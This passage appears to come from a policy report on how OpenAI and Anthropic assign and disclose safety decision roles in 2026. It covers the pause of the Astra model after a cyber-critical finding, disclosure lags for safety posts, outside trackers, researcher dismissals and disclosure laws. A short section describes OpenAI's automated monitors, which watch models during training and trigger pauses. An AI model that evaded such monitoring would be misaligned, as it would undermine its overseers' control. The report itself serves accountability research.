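The Astra finding appears to be the kind of case the fast track is meant for, but OpenAI did not mention the fast track or the SAG when it announced the finding on 7 August. Under the rules, the leadership can act without the SAG, so Altman or a designee may have decided first and the SAG may have considered the finding only afterwards.

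The framework requires a halt on Critical models until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August, the company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. This may well have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it could argue that the new controls were the required safeguards. Someone still had to choose that reading over a stricter one that would have stopped all work on the model, and this was probably the most consequential judgement of the month.

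The rules were also out of date by OpenAI's own standard. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) was still calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and it had not replaced the 2025 version when Astra's results came in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". So whoever made the decision had to improvise to some extent, and the published rules are a poorer guide than usual to who that person or group was.

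The slowdown involved several decisions, which news stories often treated as one. The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) on OpenAI's latest models. The company later said this pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the Astra finding was not the only cause of the delay. The table lists the main steps and what OpenAI has disclosed about who took them.

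| When (2026) | Decision | Who decided, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks | "We" |
| 6 or 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause work on it that falls short of the new controls | "We" |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | "We" |
| By 1 September | Declare that Astra meets the Critical threshold | "We" |
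| By 3 September | Accept the safeguards as sufficient for public launch | The SAG recommended, and "OpenAI leadership" determined |

The date of the second decision is slightly uncertain. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion "last night", but on 18 August it dated the determination to 7 August. A meeting that ran past midnight could explain the difference. The discrepancy matters little for most purposes, but a forum trying to reconstruct the decision would want an exact record.

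The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. In it, OpenAI wrote that an internal report on safeguards had informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination. This confirms that the SAG was functioning in early September, after Agarwal's exit and the reorganisation, and that OpenAI followed its own sequence for the launch. But the statement is about the decision to release Astra, and isn't evidence of how OpenAI decided to slow Astra down four weeks earlier.

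TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who made the decision, and the company did not say in its later posts on Astra, of 18 August and 1 September, either. An executive may have claimed responsibility in an interview since then. Outsiders can work out who probably took part. Altman had the final say unless he had delegated it. Jain ran safety systems, under Glaese. The chair of the SAG should have been central to the decision, but the public knows less about the chair than about the others.

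A White House official said that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials could presumably have asked whoever contacted them how the decision was made. The word "voluntarily" suggests that they regarded the information as a courtesy.

Although the public does not know who made the decision, OpenAI did slow down, at considerable sacrifice. At the time, it had an interim or very new head of safety and no clear Head of Preparedness, and its safety organisation was being reshuffled. This counts against the idea that restraint depends on a publicly known officer. But it is only one case, and OpenAI had strong reason to look careful because it had just suffered a humiliating security failure. The decision-maker's identity would matter more if Astra had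 gone ahead and done damage, or if someone had argued for a longer pause and lost, which people outside the company cannot know.

### A new power to stop training

The 18 August post also described a change in who can stop a model. OpenAI had set up automated monitors to watch its most capable models during training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

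This gives working-level staff the power to stop work, at least briefly, which the framework had kept near the top of the company. The change is probably sensible, because staff need to stop a model that is breaking into something before the SAG can meet. It also makes it harder to decide whose names the public should know. The people on call change from shift to shift, and publishing their names would expose them to harassment while telling the public little. Whoever can overrule them and restart the work is more important, but OpenAI did not identify that role in its description of the system.

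### From September to December 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company had promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework and to involve outside organisations in the work, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. If it has not, the governance rules of April 2025 still apply, including the one that lets the leadership appoint the SAG without consulting the board.

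Safety staff turnover continued in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish the SAG's membership, so its own documents don't show whether any of the three was a member.

After Madry, Candela and Scandinaro, OpenAI does not seem to have named a fourth Head of Preparedness, advertised for one, or announced that the job no longer exists. The title is still in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

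## How outsiders learned who held the roles

Ten changes in senior safety posts at Anthropic and OpenAI, including first appointments, became public between September 2023 and August 2026. The companies announced four unprompted. Outsiders learned of the other six from reporters, a forum thread and an executive's LinkedIn page, after delays of a few days to most of a year.

### Announcements, forum comments and profiles

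A company announcement, when there is one, is the best of these channels because it comes from people who know the answer and is usually dated. But the company chooses which changes to announce. All four announced changes were appointments: Madry in 2023, Zico Kolter and Jared Kaplan in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro in 2026. When Candela and later Scandinaro stopped being Head of Preparedness, OpenAI had no successor to present and seems to have announced nothing. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer announcing appointments, which are good news, to announcing exits, which invite questions. Anyone who relies on announcements will therefore go on believing that people hold jobs they have left.

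Staff comments on forums fill some of the gaps, mostly by luck. Outsiders learned that McCandlish was RSO only because an Anthropic employee answered a reader's question on LessWrong. The employee also described how complaints were handled. About a year and a half later, Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, describes much the same arrangement, in which complaints go to the RSO and complaints about the RSO go to the president. AIWI also gave the officer as "currently Jared Kaplan", which confirms that he still had the job fourteen months after Anthropic announced his appointment.

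A forum comment carries no promise of an update, though, and most readers will never find it.

Professional profiles are useful for spotting departures because people tend to update their job history, as Candela did, even when their employer would rather not draw attention to the change. But outsiders can't monitor SAG members' LinkedIn pages without knowing who the members are, and the profile of someone who has left won't identify the successor. The accuracy of a listed title also depends on the officeholder, who chooses the wording and the date.

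### Reporters and press offices

Leaks are often the fastest way to learn of a change, and sometimes the only way when a company would rather keep it quiet. Their quality varies widely. Wired's reporter had seen an internal memo about Johannes Heidecke's exit, and so could give names, titles and reporting lines within days. The Information had only one anonymous source on Madry's successor, and Altman soon gave different names.

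Reporters also follow seniority and drama more than formal authority. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, a figure TNW repeated. A SAG member who was not an executive could have joined and left in the same months without appearing in any such count.

OpenAI's spokespeople told outsiders that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the SAG in 2025 and that the research leaders for the main catastrophic risks reported to Saachi Jain in 2026. In both cases the company was responding to an awkward story about something else. Wired had already named Jain in July as interim head of safety systems, but OpenAI did not disclose that the research leaders reported to her until it disputed TNW's article, for which nobody had asked it to comment. A press office will usually answer the question it is asked and has no duty to correct the answer later. It can also be imprecise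 about titles, as the doubt over whether Jain was still "interim" shows.

### Advertisements, policy texts and filings

A job advertisement is good evidence that a post exists and decent evidence that it is empty or soon will be. It can also describe the work more frankly than a policy does. In its advertisement for a Head of Preparedness, OpenAI called the new head the "directly responsible leader", in charge of a "small, high-impact team". The company did not mention who had held the job before or how long it had been open. A reader who saw only the advertisement could not have told whether the job had been vacant for ten days or ten months, or whether the company planned to replace someone who still held it. When an advertisement disappears, the company may have filled the post or dropped it.

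Comparing old and new versions of a safety framework is slow work, but it can reveal changes in power that companies are unlikely to announce. For example, it shows that OpenAI's leadership no longer has to consult the board about the SAG's membership. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments between February and August 2025. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

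The comparison is nearly useless for learning who holds a role, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks refer to roles by title. Kaplan could have handed the RSO role to someone else at any time since October 2024 without Anthropic having to change the policy's text.

Securities filings could become a more useful source on who holds these roles. US rules give listed companies four business days to report that a director or one of a few top officers has left. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and once listed it would have to report when a director leaves the board, which would cover the members of the SSC. A Head of Preparedness or an SAG chair would probably fall outside the rule unless that person also held one of the company's top jobs. A prospectus has the same limit because it gives investors biographies of the executive officers, who rank well above a committee of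 technical staff.

### How long each change took to surface

The table lists the ten changes and gives uncertain dates as ranges. It omits Lilian Weng's departure from OpenAI in November 2024 because outsiders do not know whether she still co-led Preparedness by then.

| Change | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCandlish becomes Anthropic's RSO | 19 September to mid-October 2023 | Summer 2024 | A colleague, on LessWrong | 230 to 347 days |
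| Madry leads OpenAI's Preparedness team | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown, probably short |
| OpenAI moves Madry to other work | 16 to 21 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | The Information | 2 to 7 days |
| Kolter becomes chair of OpenAI's SSC | By September 2024 | September 2024 | OpenAI | Unknown, probably short |
| Kaplan replaces McCandlish as RSO | October 2024 | 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Probably none |
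| Agarwal becomes chair of OpenAI's SAG | About mid-February 2025 | 15 April 2025 | A spokesperson, in reply to Obsolete | 45 to 75 days |
| Candela leaves Preparedness | About 24 March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | Candela, on LinkedIn | About 21 days |
| Scandinaro becomes Head of Preparedness | Early February 2026 | Early February 2026 | Altman, on X | Close to none |
| Heidecke tells staff he is leaving; Jain becomes interim head of safety systems | 6 to 10 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | Wired | 0 to 4 days |
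| Scandinaro moves to other work | About 25 to 31 July 2026 | 16 or 17 August 2026 | *Financial Times* | 16 to 23 days |

The *Financial Times* put the reorganisation at the end of July, which could reasonably mean any day from 25 to 31 July, and Scandinaro presumably changed jobs at the same time. An entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, is dated 16 August, and Dent covered the report on the morning of 17 August. The public could first have read about his exit on one of those two days, so the gap was between 16 days (31 July to 16 August) and 23 days (25 July to 17 August).

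The lag for McCandlish's appointment is harder to date because both its start and its end are uncertain. He may have started on 19 September 2023, when the policy took effect, but Anthropic said in mid-October 2024 only that he had held the role "over the last year", so a start in mid-October 2023 is also possible. The LessWrong reply dates from the summer of 2024, between 1 June and 31 August. The lag was therefore between 230 and 347 days. If a remark in a comment thread doesn't count as informing the public, the lag ends with Anthropic's own announcement and is at least a year.

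These figures almost certainly understate how much developers keep to themselves, because the table includes only changes that somebody revealed. It omits changes that are still undisclosed, including those with the longest lags. Agarwal's role came to light by accident, when Obsolete asked OpenAI about Candela. If Candela had not posted about his new job that week, outsiders might still not know that Agarwal ever chaired the SAG.

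The public record has at least one apparent gap. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who, if anyone, replaced Agarwal as chair.

Eight of the table's ten rows are about OpenAI, and none is about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has had more turmoil than most, but it also has more reporters watching it and, until recently, had staff who were unusually willing to talk. Outsiders can't see a change of officer at a company that never named one, so a company missing from the table may have had no changes or may just be more secretive.

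### What the outside trackers record

Several organisations grade or compare developers' safety practices, but none appears to keep a list of who holds safety decision authority.

The best-known outside assessment of AI companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in six domains, based on 37 indicators. None of the indicator summaries includes naming the person responsible. The closest indicator is "Risk Governance", for which the reviewers consider whether a company has "clear risk ownership" and independent oversight. It counts towards the grade for safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. For governance and accountability, which covers company structure and whistleblowing, the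 same five got B, C, C-, D+ and F, in the same order.

Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any reviewer marked OpenAI down for a vacant post or gave Anthropic credit for announcing Kaplan.

The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind appoint "an executive risk officer", and they found it unclear which body there could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They also want OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the SAG. But Google DeepMind could appoint the officer without telling the public who it was. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five weeks before the news of Heidecke's exit, so the current grades don't reflect what happened to OpenAI's safety posts that summer.

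SaferAI's ratings are more fine-grained. In a version of their study from March 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Three of the criteria are close to the question of who holds which role:

- **An executive risk officer.** Anthropic scored 75% for having an RSO. G42, an Emirati company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, got 25% for partial equivalents, and the other nine companies got zero.
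- **Owners for each risk.** Microsoft scored highest, at 75%, because it delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. Anthropic and Nvidia got 50%, and eight companies got 25% or less.
- **A public description of the governance structure.** Microsoft scored 90%, OpenAI 75%, Anthropic 50%, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10% each.

The assessors scored the text of the frameworks, so a company earns these marks for describing a post, whether or not anyone holds it. Anthropic would still have got its 75% if Kaplan had resigned the day before and nobody had replaced him. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic for describing its governance, although its framework doesn't name any members of the SAG. The scores therefore aren't evidence about who holds the posts. This isn't a mistake by SaferAI, and the authors warn that documented commitments may not match what companies do.

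A change in a score also doesn't reveal who held a role. xAI scored 75% for risk owners in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet of SaferAI's scores, but only 25% in the later study. xAI may have made its framework vaguer, or the assessors may have become stricter. The drop doesn't show whether a particular executive had changed jobs. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so some of these scores may have changed.

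The remaining trackers are less relevant to who holds the roles. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes what frameworks have in common and gives no scores. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "accountability" as an element, but the term refers to a company's intention to set up internal and external oversight structures, not to the names of the people in them. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly covers what developers disclose about their models, so it is not an obvious place to look for an officer's name. The Future of Life Institute cites the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions.

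AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covered internal governance, including whether staff could take safety concerns to the board anonymously. Stein-Perlman last updated it on 15 September 2025, before OpenAI advertised for, hired and then moved a Head of Preparedness.

The OECD entry is the nearest thing to a record of a vacancy. It classifies the reported break-up of the Preparedness team as an "AI Hazard". An AI system wrote the summary, which presents the break-up as fact and doesn't mention that OpenAI disputes it. A plain list with a name, a role, two dates and a source for each change would be more useful and fairly easy to maintain, at least for the changes that are already public.

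### Dependence on insiders

All six changes that companies did not announce became public because someone inside the company disclosed them. Candela wrote about his own move, an Anthropic employee answered a stranger's question, and a spokesperson confirmed Agarwal's role. In the other three cases, unnamed people presumably told reporters what they knew or showed them a memo.

The trackers depend on insiders too. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about what they don't publish, but only five of the nine answered in 2026. The institute also credits investigative journalism with revealing undisclosed practices. Stein-Perlman once raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 after an employee corrected his reading of the company's policies. An employee at another company might have raised its score the same way, or might have worried about getting into trouble.

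In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told her that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not give specifics or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In its public statement, carried by ABC News, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

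The researchers give a different account of their dismissals. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had given Wang the access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied being the source for an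 article in The Information about Astra, and said they had not told the press about their dismissals.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. The two sides agree that the stated reason was handling of information, but disagree over whether it was the real reason. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three called the stated reasons pretexts, and that OpenAI had repeatedly denied this. Both accounts could be partly true, for example if the researchers broke a rule that managers had not enforced before. Korbak and colleagues come close to describing this themselves when they write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time".

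In the public accounts, OpenAI has not accused any of the three of revealing who held a safety role, but the dismissals may still discourage other employees from doing so. An employee who knows who chairs the SAG has no obvious way to tell whether the name counts as sensitive information. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. A cautious colleague who saw that would probably not answer a question about the chair on LessWrong, whatever the true reason for the firings. The letter includes a request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and a clear rule might help here even if it were fairly strict.

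The letter is an example of how much insiders hold back. The three addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, and they mention that it went out on an email thread, so they must have known who at least some of the recipients were. In the published version they named only the committees, even though they were in an open dispute with the company and had little left to lose there. Korbak likewise wrote that he had met "OpenAI's head of safety" without giving a name.

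There is some evidence that information still leaks out. Somebody told the *Wall Street Journal* about the dismissals, and if the three are telling the truth, it wasn't them. But a drop in leaks would be very hard to detect, because outsiders would also hear about fewer changes if fewer were happening.

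## What laws and regulators require developers to say about responsible individuals

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to publicly name the people who hold safety decision roles. California, New York and the European Union require large developers to describe how they govern safety, but a description by job title satisfies each requirement. The rules that come closest to requiring public naming are conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025 so that two state attorneys general would not block its restructuring, and US securities rules for companies that sell shares to the public.

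### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law doesn't specify those practices. It doesn't require a developer to create a safety post, give anyone the power to stop a release, or name whoever has that power.

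Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and the report must include a way to contact the company. A web form would probably satisfy this requirement.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Replacing an officer doesn't change a framework that uses only titles, so the duty doesn't apply. A developer that names the officer in its framework would have to consider, at each replacement, whether the change was material and needed a published justification, which gives companies a small reason to leave names out.

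A vacancy could still violate SB 53. Suppose a company's framework requires a certain officer to approve every risk assessment, and the post has been empty for six months. The company has either skipped the approvals or let someone else give them, and either looks like a failure to comply with the framework. If the company told the public that it was following the framework, it may also have violated SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two state laws, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

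The attorney general would first have to learn that the post was empty, and developers have no duty to report a vacancy. An employee might report it, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so an employee who answered a question on LessWrong about an officeholder could not rely on it.

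Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from the RSP, which creates the RSO. If the compliance framework is the document that counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise about the RSO without necessarily breaking California law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's lawmakers came closer to requiring developers to designate a responsible person, then dropped the idea. The first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol". According to the law firm Jones Walker, the protocol had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Hochul had signed on the understanding that the legislature would amend the act. The amended version, which became law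 on 27 March 2026, omits the clause on senior personnel. Cooley explains that it replaces the protocol with a framework whose required contents come from California's law.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, because "designate" doesn't obviously mean "name". A developer could perhaps have designated its chief compliance officer by title. The original act also allowed redactions to protect employees' privacy, which might have kept a name out of the published version. But someone senior would have had to hold the responsibility, and leaving the post empty would have been hard to reconcile with the act. Under the amended act, a vacancy is a problem only if the developer has promised in its own framework that someone holds the post.

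From 1 January 2027, the amended act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law on these statements, requires each one to give the name and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact. The first is responsible for receiving inquiries about the act from government bodies. The company must file again every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially.

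This duty to name individuals and keep the names current goes beyond what California requires. But in effect, the contacts only have to be reachable, so a company can choose three lawyers who have never taken part in a decision to release a model. The office could use the contacts to find out who made a decision, if it asks and the company is willing to answer.

The public may not see even these names, because the office will leave the contact information out of its published list of developers that have filed. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts only two kinds of document from New York's public records law: incident reports and assessments of the risks from models that developers use internally. The exemption does not mention disclosure statements, so a journalist could request one in 2027, and the office would need some other ground,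 such as personal privacy, to withhold the names.

The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general can also sue over other violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A failure to file might also count, since these violations include not transmitting a required document.

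Without a new law, the office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and a rule requiring developers to register their safety officeholders seems to fit. However, the act's examples are about incidents and frameworks, and the office is very new. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire only in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

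### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most advanced models four main duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating models, mitigating large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. None of these is a duty to name a responsible officer. A code of practice sets out the duties in more detail, and companies can sign it to make compliance easier to demonstrate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, but Meta declined.

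The safety chapter of the code, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, is much more specific than either state law about who should be responsible for what. Signatories undertake to define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- **Oversight** of the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk.
- **Ownership**, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents.
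- **Support and monitoring** of the people who manage the risks.
- **Assurance** to the board, or a similar independent body, that the process is adequate.

Companies can divide these responsibilities to suit their structure, but the chapter describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient. A board committee oversees the process. Executives who run research or product development can own the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and must not also run the research or product work that could create the risk.

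Both companies have had arrangements that may not meet that last condition. OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, in July 2026, and Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became RSO. Neither fact shows a breach, because another executive may do the monitoring and the code's example arrangement is only one way to comply. A regulator would still have good reason to ask who does the monitoring.

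The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signatories describe the allocation of responsibility in their safety frameworks and give the office the unredacted text, with any updates, within five business days of confirming it. They can apparently use job titles instead of names. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish high-level summaries of their frameworks only when that is needed to reduce risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one such summary, so the AI Office has probably seen more about OpenAI's internal structure than anyone else outside the company, though not necessarily any names.

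As in California, a company whose framework uses titles wouldn't have to update it when someone new takes the job. The AI Office can still get the name, because the Commission may demand information to check compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the AI Act or give misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. This is by far the largest penalty in the AI laws described here, but a company would incur it for breaching the Act, not merely for departing from the code's preferred division of jobs.

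### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

A public document does name one OpenAI officeholder. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a for-profit corporation that its nonprofit parent controls. To do this, it needed no objection from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection with conditions, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

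Both agreements cover the SSC, which remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The chair, Zico Kolter, must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the business. He may attend the business's board meetings as an observer and see the information its directors receive. The Associated Press reported that Kolter is the only person besides Bonta named in the California memorandum.

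Kolter told the news agency that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. That may be true from OpenAI's point of view, but a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, and would find it harder to quietly weaken a commitment to two attorneys general. Outsiders also know who holds this power and what he can do with it, which is not true of the SAG.

It is less clear what OpenAI must disclose when Kolter leaves. OpenAI agreed to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance. A new SSC chair might count as one, or OpenAI might regard it as an ordinary board appointment. Any notice would go to the attorney general, not the public. US nonprofits must list their directors in public tax returns, but a return often appears a year or so after the period it covers and need not identify committee chairs.

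Both attorneys general supervise charities in their states, so they could go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments. Outsiders can't learn from the agreements who holds OpenAI's other safety decision roles.

### Securities rules

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to name its leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing, is dated 26 October, and OpenAI is also preparing to list. The two most relevant Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules are not about safety.

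Item 401 of Regulation S-K requires companies to list every director and executive officer in a prospectus and in annual filings, with each person's age, experience and "all positions and offices" at the company. An executive officer is the president, a vice president in charge of a main part of the business, or anyone else with a "policy making function".

There is a good case that Anthropic's RSO meets that definition, because the RSO and the chief executive share the final say on decisions that can determine whether the company has a product to sell. Anthropic could reply that the RSO applies a policy the board approved rather than making policy. That argument would make little difference for an RSO who is also chief science officer, since the company would probably have to list that person for the main job anyway. Because the company must give all of a listed person's positions, it should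 then have to disclose the RSO title too, unless it treats the role as an internal assignment rather than an office.

A Head of Preparedness, who has no formal power and works below other executives, would probably fall outside the definition of an executive officer. But Item 401 also covers "significant employees", who are not executive officers but are important to the business. The SEC gives research scientists as one example. OpenAI could reasonably include the head of its work on catastrophic risk in this group, although the company would make that judgement itself. The clause mainly affects companies listing for the first time, because those already filing regular reports with the SEC are exempt. A Head of Preparedness could therefore be named in the prospectus but not in later filings, so the disclosure would eventually go out of date.

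The second rule, Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, gives listed companies four business days to report a departure. It covers directors, the president, the principal executive, financial, accounting and operating officers, and the "named executive officers", who are the chief executive, the finance chief and usually the three other best-paid executive officers. Companies also have to report new directors and most new top officers.

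An RSO who is also one of the best-paid executives would trigger a report by leaving the company. Handing the RSO role to a colleague probably would not, because the executive would keep the job that put them on the list. If the two companies had been publicly listed since 2023, probably none of the ten changes of safety post that became public between then and August 2026 would have required a filing. Kolter's case comes closest, since OpenAI would have had to report his election to the board in August 2024 and the committees he joined, but not his becoming chair of the SSC the following month.

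The SEC can take action against companies that file late or leave out required information, and investors can sue over a prospectus that misled them on something important. The risk of investor lawsuits might do more to keep safety posts filled than either naming rule. If a company told investors that an RSO checked its most dangerous models while the post was vacant, they could sue after an accident.

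The table compares the rules. All but the RAISE Act apply already, at least to the companies they cover.

| Rule | Must a responsible person exist? | Must the company name them, and to whom? | Must it report a change? | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No. The company describes its governance practices | No | Only a material change to the framework, in public, within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
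| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Three contacts, who need no safety authority | Yes, to a state office | Yes, if material, to the same office | $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other violations |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Yes, at board and executive level | Not clearly. The AI Office receives a description of who is responsible | Updates to the framework, to the AI Office, within five business days | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
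| OpenAI's undertakings | Yes, a chair of the SSC | The California memorandum names Kolter publicly | Advance notice to Delaware of significant governance changes, which may not include a new chair | Court action by either attorney general |
| Regulation S-K, Item 401 | No safety post | Directors, executive officers and some significant employees, publicly | In annual filings, for directors and executive officers | SEC action or investor lawsuits |
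| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | No safety post | Directors and a few top officers, publicly | Yes, within four business days | SEC action |

### Letters, subpoenas and testimony

Officials don't have to wait for a company to file something. They can ask, and some of them can insist on an answer.

Members of Congress usually start with a letter, which a company can answer as fully or vaguely as it likes. In July 2024, just as Madry was leaving Preparedness, senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety commitments. Jason Kwon, then the company's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of that month. Press accounts of his letter focus on what OpenAI promised, such as computing power for safety research, rather than on who would carry it out. If members asked who currently holds each post and when they took over, it would at least be obvious if the company avoided the question. To force an answer,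 Congress would need a subpoena, which normally requires the support of a committee or its chair.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already demand information from AI developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that it can ask a court to enforce. The demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's source said the agency also planned to make top AI executives testify.

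The FTC started doing so twelve days later. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026: *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that the agency had sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives that day, and that individuals at other AI companies had also received them. The spokesperson gave no further detail, so outsiders don't know whether the RSO is among the witnesses. OpenAI was the only other AI company known to have received a subpoena by then, so it is the most likely employer of those other individuals.

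The reported subjects of the FTC's demands don't include the names of safety officeholders, but the agency will probably learn some of them. Internal records about an incident tend to show who received the warnings and who made the decisions. Agency lawyers can also ask witnesses under oath who approved something, and witnesses who lie can be prosecuted. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it may not care who chaired the SAG unless that bears on an incident or on something the company told its customers.

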